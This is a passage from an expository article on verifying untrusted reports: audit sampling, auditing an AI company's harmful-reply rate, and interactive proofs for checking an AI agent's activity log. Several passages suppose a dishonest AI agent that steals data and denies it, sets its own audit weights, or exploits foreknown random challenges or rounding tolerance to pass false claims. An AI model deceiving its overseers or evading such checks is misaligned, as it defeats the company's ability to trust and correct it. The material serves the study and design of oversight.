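Officials also have to find the ballot for a chosen record, which is difficult when machines shuffle the ballots to protect voters' privacy. On average, they would have to read the identifiers on half the batch to find one ballot. Fuller and colleagues suggest picking a ballot first, reading its printed identifier and then looking up the record. A dishonest machine could defeat this by printing the same identifier on several ballots, so that other records could contain invented votes. Officials therefore check their sample for repeated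 identifiers.

The sample needed to find repeats grows with the square root of the total number of ballots, so this method, unlike ordinary spot checks, requires a larger sample in larger elections. At a 1 percent margin in Connecticut, it requires about 40,000 ballots, compared with 89,000 for polling. At a 3 percent margin in California, it requires about 66,000, compared with 10,000 for polling.

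### Auditing claims about an AI model

An AI company that publishes a rate of harmful replies could let an auditor check the individual scores behind it. Couteau and colleagues worked out how much of the scoring the auditor can leave to the company.

Suppose the company claims that 5 percent of its model's replies are harmful. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of it, and reject it if the rate is more than three points away. The gap g is the difference between these two limits, here 0.02. If the true rate falls between the limits, the auditor may decide either way.

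The auditor collects 8 ln(2/δ)/g² random conversations, where δ is the error it allows at each stage. For δ = 5 percent, that is 73,778 conversations. The company scores them all and returns the scores. The auditor rejects the claim if the average score is more than two percentage points from 5 percent. Otherwise it picks 598 of these conversations at random, scores them itself, and rejects the claim if any score differs from the company's.

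If the true rate is above 8 percent, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the rate in the sample is 7.5 percent or lower. If the sample rate is above 7.5 percent, the company can report the average of 7 percent or less that it needs to pass only if more than 0.5 percent of its scores are false. There is less than a 5 percent chance that 598 random checks miss all of these false scores. The false claim therefore passes at most 10 percent of the time.

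An auditor working alone could reach the same error rate by scoring about 15,000 conversations. With the company's help, the auditor scores 598, although the two together do far more scoring than the auditor would alone. The arrangement makes sense if the company can score conversations more cheaply than the auditor, or if the company needs the certificate and should pay for it.

In general, the company scores on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no procedure can reduce either number by more than a constant factor. The auditor needs on the order of 1/g because changing a share of about 1.5g of the cases from harmless to harmful can be enough to make an acceptable claim unacceptable. A dishonest company can answer as if nothing had changed, so the auditor has to rescore one of the changed cases to notice.

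The company's 1/g² scores are also necessary if the auditor does far fewer. An auditor could perform the honest company's part itself, which would make the combined procedure an ordinary statistical test. Such a test needs at least about 1/g² scores to distinguish two rates that differ by about g.

The auditor must also collect about 1/g² fresh conversations itself, even though it scores few of them. A dishonest company can behave exactly as an honest one with an acceptable rate would, so the auditor can detect a different rate only from its own sample. Asking the company more questions does not reduce this number. Fewer conversations can be enough when the claimed rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For example, if the company claims its model never gives harmful replies, 150 random conversations with no harmful reply rule out a rate above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

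Auditing takes less work if a public program generates artificial conversations from random numbers, because the auditor can generate only the ones it rescores, on the order of 1/g. If the parties took the random numbers from a future lottery draw, any number of auditors could reuse the company's scores. For ten criteria instead of one, the number of conversations in the example rises only from about 74,000 to 120,000. However, the result applies to the artificial conversations, and the rate among real users may differ.

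In both cases, the company has to freeze its model before anyone draws the sample, and the certificate is evidence only about that version. If the company could update the model afterwards, it could correct the model's behavior on only the sampled conversations.

The audit needs more scores when the company and the auditor disagree about them. If they disagree on average by κ, the true rate can look κ worse to the auditor when the claim is acceptable and κ better when it is not, so the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. In the example, honest disagreement about one conversation in 200 reduces the gap from 0.02 to 0.01, and both parties need about four times as many scores. Disagreement about one conversation in 100 would eliminate the gap. The auditor also has to count mismatches and accept the claim if they stay below a threshold, rather than reject it at the first mismatch.

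### Rare, serious falsehoods

Election audits can ignore a handful of false records because a handful can't change the winner unless the result is extremely close. But the company with the log may care about a single entry. If the agent stole a customer database in one operation and denied it, the company would have to check 950,000 of the million entries, without repeats, for a 95 percent chance of finding the lie.

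A customer can avoid this problem by encoding a file before storing it, but that option doesn't exist for past operations. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) combines random checks with an error-correcting code, which can restore small amounts of lost data. The server then has to lose a larger share of the blocks before the customer loses any of the file, and random checks are good at detecting large losses.

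Severe penalties don't easily make up for a low chance of detection either. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers an agent that gains V from a successful lie and loses L if it is caught, which happens with probability p. If lying and telling the truth take the same effort, lying has no expected benefit when p(V + L) is at least V. For the single false entry and 299 checks, p is about 0.0003, so the penalty would have to be more than 3,300 times the gain.

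Bańka and Chudziak also ran an experiment in which one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another checked some of its claims at random. The second agent approved few bad trades at any of the audit rates tested. This result is encouraging for short proposals with a few checkable claims, but it is weak evidence about whether random checks would catch one lie in a very long report.

The company is more likely to catch a harmful lie if it more often checks the entries where a lie would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the million operations opened customer files, and the company makes each of these 1,000 times as likely to be picked as any other operation. Then 299 checks have about a 14 percent chance of finding a single false entry among them, compared with 0.03 percent if every operation is equally likely to be picked. With 1,000 checks, the company could examine all of these operations and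 be certain to find the false entry.

The improvement leaves only about half of the 299 checks for the other entries. If 1 percent of those entries are false, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 percent. An auditor of an AI model has a similar choice. To measure the rate of harmful replies for a group that makes up 2 percent of users as precisely as for all users, the auditor needs about 50 times as many random conversations, unless it can sample from that group directly.

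More generally, the company can give each entry a weight and pick entries in proportion to their weights. In the sampling formula, ε is then the false entries' share of the total weight. If the weight is the amount of data an operation opened, 299 checks have a 95 percent chance of exposing false entries that cover 1 percent of the data, even if a single operation opened that entire 1 percent. Fuller and colleagues similarly pick batches in proportion to their reported size, because errors in large batches can affect more votes.

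The agent must not be able to set the weights, since it could describe the theft as a trivial operation. The election officials use the machine's own batch sizes, but only after checking them against the scales. The company would need a trusted record of which files each operation opened, and it would still have to judge which files matter. A file containing an administrator's password may be only a few bytes long, so a company that weights operations by the amount of data would almost never check the operation that stole it.

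## Interactive proofs: asking the reporter follow-up questions

Spot checks will probably miss a single false entry. A secret fingerprint will almost certainly expose it, but the company has to receive the whole log and compute its own results from it. In an *interactive proof*, the agent keeps the log and states only a result, such as a total. The company then asks a short series of random follow-up questions. Each answer has to agree with the one before, and the company compares the last one with a single number it computed from the real data. If the result is wrong, even because of one entry, it will almost certainly fail these checks.

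### The sum-check protocol

Most interactive proofs build on the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in the early 1990s. Suppose the record has four entries, 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10. A counter could check this total, but the protocol also works for totals that no simple counter can provide.

The first step is to turn the record into a formula. The company numbers the four positions with two binary digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and uses

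f(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂.

This gives 3 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 4 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 1). Every list of four numbers has exactly one such formula in which no variable is squared. The formula can also be evaluated at points that are not positions in the record. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a prime p, here 101.

The company picks a secret random point, say (40, 5), and computes f(40, 5) = 33 from the real data. This is its trusted number. The conversation then has three steps:

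1. The agent states the total and sends a straight line g₁(x), which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The company checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) is the stated total.
2. The company reveals its first coordinate, 40. The agent sends a second line g₂(x), which should equal f(40, x). The company checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) equals g₁(40).
3. The company calculates g₂(5) and compares it with 33.

The table compares an honest agent with one that pretends the second entry is 2 and therefore claims a total of 11.

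| | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| First line | 4 + 2x | 5 + x |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Its value at 40 | 84 | 45 |
| Second line | 43 − 2x | 43 − 41x |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 43 + 41 = 84 | 43 + 2 = 45 |
| Its value at 5 | 33 | 40 |
| Company's trusted number | 33 | 33 |

The dishonest agent passes both intermediate checks and fails the last one. It cannot send the true first line, because that line's values add up to 10, so it has to send a different one. Two different lines have the same value at no more than one point, which here is 1. For any other first coordinate, the agent has committed itself to a new false claim, in this case 45 instead of 84, and needs a false second line to support it.

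The agent can choose any line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 45, such as 22 + x, which matches the true line only at 7. But it doesn't know the company's second coordinate when it chooses. In each round, the chance that the company's coordinate lands where the false line matches the true one is at most 1 in 101, so the false total passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent.

The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove the general bound. If the formula has m variables and none appears to a power higher than d, a false total passes with probability at most md/p. A million entries need 20 variables, because 2^20 is just over a million. With p = 2^61 − 1, that probability is at most about 10^(−17).

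### How an encoding spreads one error

The formula f is the *low-degree extension* of the record, and the list of its values at all possible points is an error-correcting code. The true record (3, 1, 4, 2) and the agent's version (3, 2, 4, 2) differ in one place out of four. Their extensions differ by (1 − x₁)x₂, which is zero only if x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0, so they agree at only 201 of the 10,201 possible points. Comparing the extensions at one random point would therefore reveal the difference 98 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one random entry of the records.

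The effect is much stronger for longer records. With a million entries and a 61-bit prime, changing one entry changes the extension at all but about one point in 10^17. The encoding has too many points for anyone to write out, but the company needs only one of them.

But the value at that point depends on every entry, so a company that can read only twenty network records cannot compute it. If the agent computed it from its own log, the company would learn only that the total follows from the log, and the log itself might be false.

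### Questions about a stream that has already passed

The sealed device on the outgoing line can compute the trusted number without storing the data, as Cormode and colleagues showed. Once the device has chosen its secret point, each position in the record has a fixed weight. For the point (40, 5), the four weights are 55, 7, 42 and 99. As the entries pass, the device calculates 3 × 55 + 1 × 7 + 4 × 42 + 2 × 99 = 538, which leaves remainder 33. It stores only the two coordinates and the running total. The entries can arrive in any order, and an entry can grow over time, such as a count of the messages sent to one customer.

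This lets the device check results that would otherwise require it to remember the whole stream. Suppose it sees one list of the operations that opened customer files and another of those that sent data out, and the agent claims that a certain number did both. The single-message method, with a grid of 1,000 rows and columns, needed 2,000 numbers in memory and a message of up to 1,999 numbers. With follow-up questions, the device stores the values of both lists' extensions at one secret point, along with the point's coordinates, for a total of 22 numbers. The agent proves that its count equals the sum of the products of the two extensions. Its answers are now quadratic formulas instead of straight lines, so it sends three numbers in each of 20 rounds. The device's stored values take about 170 bytes, and the agent's answers take about 460 bytes.

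The advantage of follow-up questions grows with the length of the log. If the log were a million times as long, the memory and message in the single-message method would each have to grow about a thousandfold, because their product must be at least proportional to the log's length. With follow-up questions, the number of rounds would only double, from 20 to 40.

Cormode and colleagues tested both methods on the sum of the squares of the entries. With questions, the verifier's memory and the proof each stayed below one kilobyte, even for gigabytes of data. Without questions, each was far larger, though still well under a megabyte for about a billion entries. For about four million entries, the prover took 0.2 seconds with questions and several minutes without. But *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) used fast Fourier transforms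 to make the prover nearly as fast as reading the data, even without questions.

The device can also check a single entry. It picks 20 secret numbers, one for each level of a tree. At the lowest level it combines each pair of neighboring entries a and b into a + r₁b, then combines the results in pairs using r₂, and so on until one value remains, which it keeps. To prove its answer for operation 417,203, the agent gives that entry and its neighbor. The device reveals r₁, the agent gives the neighboring value on the next level, and they continue up the tree. The device then compares the result with the value it kept.

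This resembles a hash tree, but it is secure even against an agent with unlimited computing power, because the agent must give each value before learning the secret number used to combine that value with its neighbor. The agent can also use the tree to prove that it has listed every yes entry in some range. Leaving one out would almost certainly change the final value, so the method detects omissions, which spot checks of the agent's own log can't do.

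The main drawback is that the device reveals its secrets as it asks questions. It can ask the agent several questions in parallel with the same secrets, but a later question needs a new set, which the device must have prepared before the data passed. For a million entries, each set takes 21 numbers, or 1,281 bits, so about 780 sets would take as much memory as the log. Single-message methods can reuse their secrets for some kinds of questions, and they avoid the delay of exchanging messages.

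### Checking a whole computation

The sum-check protocol can check more than simple totals, because many other results can be written as sums. ZKProof (2020), a group that develops standards for cryptographic proofs, explains how to count triangles in a network. Suppose a record shows which pairs among 1,024 accounts exchanged messages, which is about a million yes/no entries. A triangle is a group of three accounts that all exchanged messages with one another. The agent claims to know how many of the roughly 178 million possible groups of three are triangles.

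Let f(X, Y) be the extension of the record, where X and Y each stand for the ten binary digits of an account number. For three accounts X, Y and Z, the product f(X, Y) × f(Y, Z) × f(X, Z) is 1 if all three pairs exchanged messages and 0 otherwise. The sum of this product over all ordered triples counts each triangle six times. The agent can prove this sum in 30 rounds with 90 numbers. For the last check, the company needs the values of f at only three points, and a device could compute those values as the record passed. The chance that a wrong count fails does not depend on how far off it is.

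*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) extended the idea to computations arranged in layers of additions and multiplications. The agent first states the final output. A sum-check conversation then reduces this claim to one about a single random point in the extension of the layer below. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a claim about one point in the extension of the input, which the company can compare with its trusted number. If the stated output is wrong, the agent almost certainly has to make a false claim at every layer, including the input.

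The length of the conversation is roughly proportional to the number of layers and grows only slowly with the number of operations in each layer. The method therefore saves a great deal of work if many operations can run in parallel, but little if each step depends on the one before.

### Proofs that the verifier barely reads

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a proof written in a redundant format, like the rewritten dinner bill. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen bits, then accepts or rejects. According to the PCP theorem, which *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) summarizes, the number of bits read can stay constant however long the original proof is, without making the rewritten proof unmanageably longer than the original. Known constructions often use error-correcting codes. In the new format, a false claim causes inconsistencies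 in many places, whereas a reader who sampled a few lines of an ordinary proof could miss a single invalid step.

PCPs can also support claims whose evidence is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an agent might claim that some timetable satisfies thousands of constraints. Once it has found one, it can prove the claim without the company having to read the timetable.

The agent must fix the proof before it learns which bits the company will read. It can do this by sending the root of a hash tree built from the proof. It then reveals the requested bits, along with the hashes needed to check them against the root. For a proof of a billion bits, these hashes take up about one kilobyte per requested bit. Cormode and colleagues showed that a device that saw the data pass once can act as the verifier here too. Because it relies on a hash tree, this method is secure only against an agent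 with limited computing power.

PCPs have influenced theory more than practical systems. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT via Code-to-PCP Holography* (November 2026) constructs proofs whose length is proportional to n log n for a computation with n operations. But the paper describes its constants as "astronomical", and no one yet knows whether the length can be proportional to n.

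Practical systems usually combine a cryptographic commitment with an interactive method. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that the fastest of these systems make good use of the sum-check protocol. a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* estimates that proving a general program ran correctly still takes close to a million times as much computation as running it.

### Reading only part of the record

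A company without a device on the line may still be able to look up individual network records. It can then use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a fraction of a trusted record while questioning a reporter that knows all of it. The verifier must accept a record that has the claimed property and reject one that is *ε-far* from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. A record is ε-far if more than a fraction ε of its entries would have to change for it to have the property. Couteau and colleagues adapt this kind of proof to audit AI models.

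In a simple protocol, the agent sends its whole log of n bits, and the company calculates the result from the log and spot-checks it by reading about 3/ε network records. More elaborate protocols shorten the agent's message and save the company from calculating the result. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Wood, 2026) describes the best general method for ordinary computers, which works for any property that a computer could check quickly in parallel. If the company reads q records and exchanges c bits with the agent, q × c is about n, apart from logarithmic factors.

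| Entries the company reads | Bits exchanged, for a million entries |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 |

The logarithmic factors could multiply these figures by a hundred or more, so sending the entire log may be easier when it has only a million entries. The method is more useful for a log with trillions of entries. Under a plausible cryptographic assumption, no efficient verifier can do much better for all such properties.

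The protocol begins with many parallel conversations of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues designed. These turn the claimed property into claims about the record's extension at many random points, and they require reading none of the record's entries. Many conversations are needed because about 2^80,800 records differ from any given million-entry record in at most 1 percent of entries. If the real record is far from having the property, none of these nearby records has it either, and the claims must be strict enough to rule them all out.

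The two parties then repeatedly fold the record into a much smaller table, in which each entry is a weighted sum of about 1/ε original entries. The agent sends this table to the company, which checks that the table satisfies the claims and then recalculates a few of its entries, chosen at random, from the network records. A higher tolerance ε therefore means fewer original entries to read but a longer message.

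No amount of conversation can reduce the number of reads much below 1/ε, for the same reason that the auditor of an AI model has to rescore some cases itself. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent doesn't know which entries the verifier reads. In the example, the company could choose the entries after the conversation or keep its choice secret.

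Wood proves that almost every property chosen at random from a large class is so irregular that the number of entries read plus the number of bits exchanged must be proportional to n, even if the verifier has a quantum computer. For more regular properties, a quantum verifier can reduce both numbers from about n^(1/2) to about n^(2/5), or from 1,000 to 250 for a million entries. But it would have to query many entries in superposition, which ordinary stored records do not allow.

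### What "close to true" leaves unprotected

Like spot checks, a proof of proximity with a 1 percent tolerance may accept the claim that no operation sent data out even if 10,000 did. To rule out even one transfer, the verifier would have to read nearly the whole record.

Checking that a record is close to satisfying a claim does not help verify some claims. For example, every record either has an even number of yes entries or is one change away from having one, so a verifier could accept every claim that the number is even and still meet the definition. A device that computed a point of the extension would avoid this problem, because a wrong count fails the sum-check test whether it is wrong by one or by thousands.

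The definition also treats all entries as equally important. Aaronson and colleagues studied proofs that measure distance with unequal weights. The verifier doesn't need to know the weights, but it must be able to draw random entries in proportion to them. For example, the company could pick affected customers at random and look up the operations that touched their data. An operation that affected many customers would come up often, even if the company didn't know how many customers each operation affected. For tolerances that aren't too small, these proofs are about as efficient as ordinary proofs of proximity. They still miss a serious operation that affects few customers.

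### Exact calculations, late questions and affordable proofs

All these proofs require a precise specification of what the agent claims to have computed. "The number of operations that did both" can be specified precisely, but "the number of harmless replies" can't, because no formula in the protocol can replace human judgment about which replies are harmless.

Like Freivalds' check, the standard sum-check protocol needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results and can give slightly different answers each time. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, presents a version that tolerates such differences. A dishonest agent could exploit that tolerance. In the four-entry example, the true and false first lines differ by 1 − x. If the company works with rounded real numbers and picks x = 0.9, the agent's error shrinks from 1 to 0.1. It could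 shrink again in later rounds until the company mistakes it for rounding.

Bitan and colleagues prove that this is unlikely if the initial error is large enough. But in their bound for real numbers, the smallest error the verifier can reliably detect grows exponentially with the product of the number of variables and the degree. A conversation with many rounds may therefore require much more precise arithmetic than the original computation.

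The agent must also give each answer before it learns the next random number. If it knew beforehand that the first coordinate was 40, it could send the line 94 + 25x. When we keep only remainders after division by 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total, 11, and its value at 40 is the true one, 84. The agent could then answer the remaining question honestly and pass.

If the company still has all the data, it can toss its coins openly during the conversation and compute the value of f at the end. According to MIT's notes, cryptography can remove the conversation by deriving each random number from the agent's earlier answers. That doesn't work directly for the sealed device, which has to choose its point before the data passes and keep it secret until the conversation.

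Finally, the procedure loses completeness if an honest agent can't carry out the computation the proof requires. For a simple sum, the agent processes about half as much data in each round as in the one before, so the whole proof takes only a small multiple of the work of adding up the entries. The most general interactive proofs require far more work. They can in principle verify any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, but *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prover's time in the original method grows exponentially with that memory. The paper's own method widens the class of computations for which the prover's time is at most a fixed power of the time the computation itself takes. That can still be far too long in practice, so an agent that fails to deliver such a proof is not necessarily hiding anything.

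## How many trusted samples or judgments interaction cannot replace

A reporter that answers follow-up questions can take over most of the verifier's computing, memory and reading, but the verifier still needs some evidence that doesn't come from the reporter. For some claims, researchers have proved that the verifier needs a minimum number of trusted samples or judgments, no matter how it questions a single reporter.

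### Proving that a choice is random

Suppose an AI agent supplies a program that picks customer accounts for a fraud review. The agent claims that each pick is equally likely to be any of one million accounts. The company can't understand the code, but it can run the program in a sealed environment, where each run gives it one trusted sample. The agent knows the exact probability that the program picks each account.

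The company is worse off here than with a log, because it can't look up a chosen entry. To learn how likely the program is to pick account 417,203, it can only wait for that account to come up.

*Total variation distance*, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If the program never picks any of the accounts in one half, it gives that half a probability of 0 instead of 1/2, so its distance from the uniform distribution is 1/2.

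Without help, the company can detect this by counting repeated picks. 5,000 samples form about 12.5 million pairs. Each pair matches with probability one in a million if the program is uniform and two in a million if it uses only half the accounts, so the company should see about 12 matching pairs in the first case and 25 in the second. With 100 samples, it would see no match at least 99 percent of the time either way, and could not tell which half of the accounts, if any, was missing. In general, testing whether a distribution over k outcomes is uniform or at least ε away from uniform takes on the order of √k/ε² samples. For a million accounts, ignoring the constant, that is 4,000 samples at a distance of 1/2 and 100,000 at a distance of 0.1.

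Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, showed that a message from the agent can't reduce this number, however long it is. The same argument covers conversations:

1. Suppose some conversation let the company verify the claim with fewer samples.
2. Only the uniform distribution satisfies the claim, and the company knows what that distribution is. It can therefore work out how an honest agent would answer any question, and play both sides of the conversation itself.
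3. If the program is uniform, the imagined agent answers as a real honest agent would, so the company accepts with high probability.
4. If the program is far from uniform, a dishonest agent could have given the same answers as the imagined one. Soundness holds against every strategy, so the company rejects with high probability.
5. The company has now tested the program alone, with fewer samples than any such test can use, which is a contradiction.

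Assuming that the agent has limited computing power doesn't help, because the dishonest agent in step 4 does no more work than an honest one. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding reporters who know the same distribution doesn't help either, if all of them may lie. The auditor of an AI model, who had to collect about 1/g² conversations, faced the same obstacle.

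The argument also applies to some claims that many distributions satisfy, as long as at least one of those distributions is hard to distinguish from others that badly violate the claim. For example, the agent might claim that the program never favors a higher-numbered account over a lower-numbered one. The uniform distribution satisfies this claim too, and verifying it also takes on the order of √k samples.

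### Where the reporter does save samples

The agent can help when an honest answer contains something the company couldn't have worked out itself. Suppose the agent claims that the program picks from only k = 500,000 accounts. Without the agent's help, the company would need on the order of k/log k samples to test this, which is not far below the number of accounts. But if the agent sends a list of the 500,000 accounts, the company can check whether its samples are on it. If every list of that length misses at least 1 percent of the picks, 299 samples have a 95 percent chance of exposing the false claim, just as in a spot check. The company couldn't have written the list itself because the list depends on the program.

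Chiesa and Gur show that √k/ε² samples, up to a constant factor, are enough to verify any property of a distribution if the reporter sends a full description of it. The verifier checks that the described distribution has the property, then tests whether its samples fit the description. Uniformity is therefore about as hard to verify as any property. A full description is often unnecessary. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) cites two-message proofs from 2022 for quantities such as entropy, which measures how unpredictable the picks are. These proofs use about √k samples, apart from logarithmic factors, while estimating the same quantities without a reporter takes nearly k.

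A verifier can need fewer than √k samples if it has more control over how it samples. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that can restrict its samples to a set of its choice, for example by making the program pick only between accounts 17 and 42. According to Du and colleagues, this stronger access reduces the number of samples to a power of log k.

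### Proving that a choice is not random

Now suppose the agent claims instead that its program targets particular accounts, and the company suspects that the program picks them at random. Canonne and colleagues show that the company can verify the agent's claim with a number of samples that doesn't depend on k.

In each round, the company secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the company runs the program and takes the account the program picks. If it lands tails, the company picks one of the million accounts at random. The company then sends the account number to the agent, which has to say whether the number came from the program or the random choice.

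If the program uses only half of the accounts, an honest agent answers "program" whenever the account is in that half. It is right every time the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails, so it is right 75 percent of the time. If the program is uniform, the account number contains no information about the coin, so no agent can be right more than 50 percent of the time. The company could play 100 rounds and accept if the agent is right at least 63 times. Each kind of error then has a probability below 1 percent. Only about 50 of the rounds use a trusted sample, and the same number would be enough for a trillion accounts.

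More generally, if the program's distance from uniform is d, the best agent is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. It answers "program" for the accounts that the program picks more often than a uniform choice would. A smaller distance requires more rounds. At d = 0.1, the agent is right 55 percent of the time, and the company needs about 1,100 rounds to keep both errors near 5 percent.

Without a reporter, the claim that a program is uniform and the claim that it isn't are equally hard to test, because any test that separates the two cases can serve for both claims. A reporter can give evidence that the program is non-uniform by telling its picks apart from random ones, which nobody could do if there were no difference. It can't prove uniformity the same way, because it would have to show that it can't tell the picks apart, and any reporter can pretend to fail.

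The method also works for positive claims. In an example from Chiesa and Gur, the reporter claims that a distribution's possible values include no two neighboring numbers. The verifier draws a sample, secretly adds either 0 or 1, and asks the reporter to recover the original number from the result. If the claim is true, only one of the two candidates is possible, so the reporter can always answer correctly. If the claim is far from true, the reporter often has to guess. This takes on the order of 1/ε samples, whereas a test without a reporter takes about √k, apart from logarithmic factors.

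In both examples, the coin has to stay secret until the agent has answered. Ordinary interactive proofs can prove as much with visible coin tosses as with secret ones, but Chiesa and Gur show that this is not true for distributions. If the verifier's messages are just visible coin tosses, the number of samples times the number of bits exchanged must be at least proportional to the number of samples the verifier would need alone. This is because the messages don't depend on the verifier's samples, so it could use one set of samples to evaluate every possible conversation without the reporter.

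The company also has to hide the program's output from the agent. Otherwise the agent could recognize the program's picks even if the program were uniform, and would pass the test with a false claim.

Canonne and colleagues consider the sale of data, where a seller wants to convince a buyer that a dataset is more than noise without giving it away, and the buyer has only a few trusted records. Canonne and colleagues also design a version in which an honest buyer learns almost nothing from the answers, because the buyer already knows how each coin landed. Other versions can show that two features of the data are related, or that two sellers' datasets differ even though each seller knows only its own.

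However, being far from uniform is a weak guarantee of quality, because a dataset that repeats one worthless record a million times would pass easily. The buyer should choose a comparison that addresses its particular concern, for example by asking the seller to distinguish its records from those in a public dataset.

The verifier also has to show some of its samples to a reporter it doesn't trust. Du and colleagues study protocols that limit how much the verifier's messages and decision can reveal about any one sample. If the limit is strict enough, secret coins no longer give the verifier an advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. A verifier with sensitive samples may therefore have to choose between protecting them and using fewer of them.

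### Results that depend on every judgment

Some claims involve human judgment rather than random samples. Theorists represent a human judge, or a database such as the web, as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but provides no formula for its answers. Suppose a judge could label each of a million chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, and the agent claims a result for some calculation on the labels. To check the claim with the sum-check protocol, the company would need the value of the labels' extension at a random point, which would require the judge to label all million replies.

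*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no other method with one reporter can avoid this problem for all calculations. Its hard case is *parity*, whether a count is even or odd. Suppose the agent claims that the number of harmful replies is even, and the company asks the judge about q of the replies.

If the claim is true, an honest agent must convince the company with probability at least 2/3. Suppose the judge would have labeled one randomly chosen reply the other way. The claim is then false, but a dishonest agent can behave exactly as the honest one did. The company can notice only if it asks about that reply, which happens with probability at most q/1,000,000. The false claim therefore passes with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000,000. To bring this down to 1/3, the company has to ask about at least 333,333 replies.

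The proof assumes that the labels follow no pattern, so the company can't infer one from the others. The proof applies to conversations of any length. It also applies if the agent has limited computing power, because pretending that one label is different takes little extra computation.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

The proof works because one label can change the result. Chen and colleagues therefore consider calculations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their most efficient method for these calculations has three steps:

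1. The agent performs the calculation, lists every question to the judge with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built from the list.
2. It proves cryptographically that it knows a list with this root, and that the calculation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are used. This step requires no judgments.
3. The company picks on the order of 1/ε entries at random. The agent reveals them, and the company puts the same questions to the judge.

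If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong, because fewer errors couldn't have changed the result. For ε = 1 percent, 299 judgments therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. An ordinary spot check of the labels would need as many judgments, but the company would have to receive all the labels and do the calculation itself.

The method also works if later questions depend on earlier answers. For instance, a judge who finds a contract clause ambiguous might get three follow-up questions about it, so one false answer could change many later questions. The definition of robustness counts only the false answer as a change, as long as the judge answers the new questions correctly. The result therefore also has to hold despite the indirect effects of a false answer.

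Chen and colleagues give several versions. The table ignores logarithmic factors and the factor for reducing the error further.

| Type of calculation | Secure against | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Any reporter | 1/ε |
| Robust, questions in d successive stages | Any reporter | d/ε |
| Robust, any number of stages | Reporters with limited computing power | 1/ε |
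| Any calculation, but the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Reporters with limited computing power | 1 |

The first two versions have *statistical soundness*, meaning even a reporter with unlimited computing power would probably fail to get a false report accepted. The others have only *computational soundness*, because a reporter with enough computing power could find two lists with the same hash-tree root, wait to see which entries the company picks, and reveal whichever list passes.

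Statistical soundness requires a different kind of commitment when there are several stages. A proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true one gives the claimed result. To keep the agent from switching between such lists, the company requires a checksum of each stage's list at the start. No two lists close to the true one share a checksum, so the agent can't find a second one that matches, however long it searches. For a list of a million bits with up to 10,000 errors, such a checksum takes 400,000 bits, compared with 256 for a typical hash.

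### One question to a structured oracle

The last version in the table needs only one answer from the oracle and doesn't require robustness, so it works even for a parity. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, so that its answers to different questions are closely related.

The agent commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. It then proves that the calculation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The company picks a random point u, has the agent reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle the question G(u). If any answer on the agent's list is wrong, F(u) differs from the oracle's answer at almost every point, just as two different logs have different fingerprints for almost every secret.

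This doesn't contradict the result of Barbara and colleagues. Their proof changes one answer and leaves the others alone, but changing a low-degree polynomial at one point changes it almost everywhere.

Extending a database to a polynomial turns it into such an oracle, but someone trustworthy must first process the whole database. A human judge can't serve as this kind of oracle, because a random point between two chatbot replies doesn't correspond to anything a person could read. Chen and colleagues regard the method as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate. Human judgment might be regular enough for that, but no proof yet covers this case.

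### How robust human judgments are

For human judges, the practical question is therefore whether it is reasonable to assume robustness. Chen and colleagues think it is, because human judgments contain errors anyway. They suggest making calculations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

The argument is convincing for averages and for comparisons with a clear winner, but much less so for the paper's main example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of a contract's 1,000 clauses is faulty, checking 299 clauses at random misses it about 70 percent of the time. The company could settle for a weaker conclusion, such as that fewer than 1 percent of the clauses are faulty, but few clients would sign a contract on that basis.

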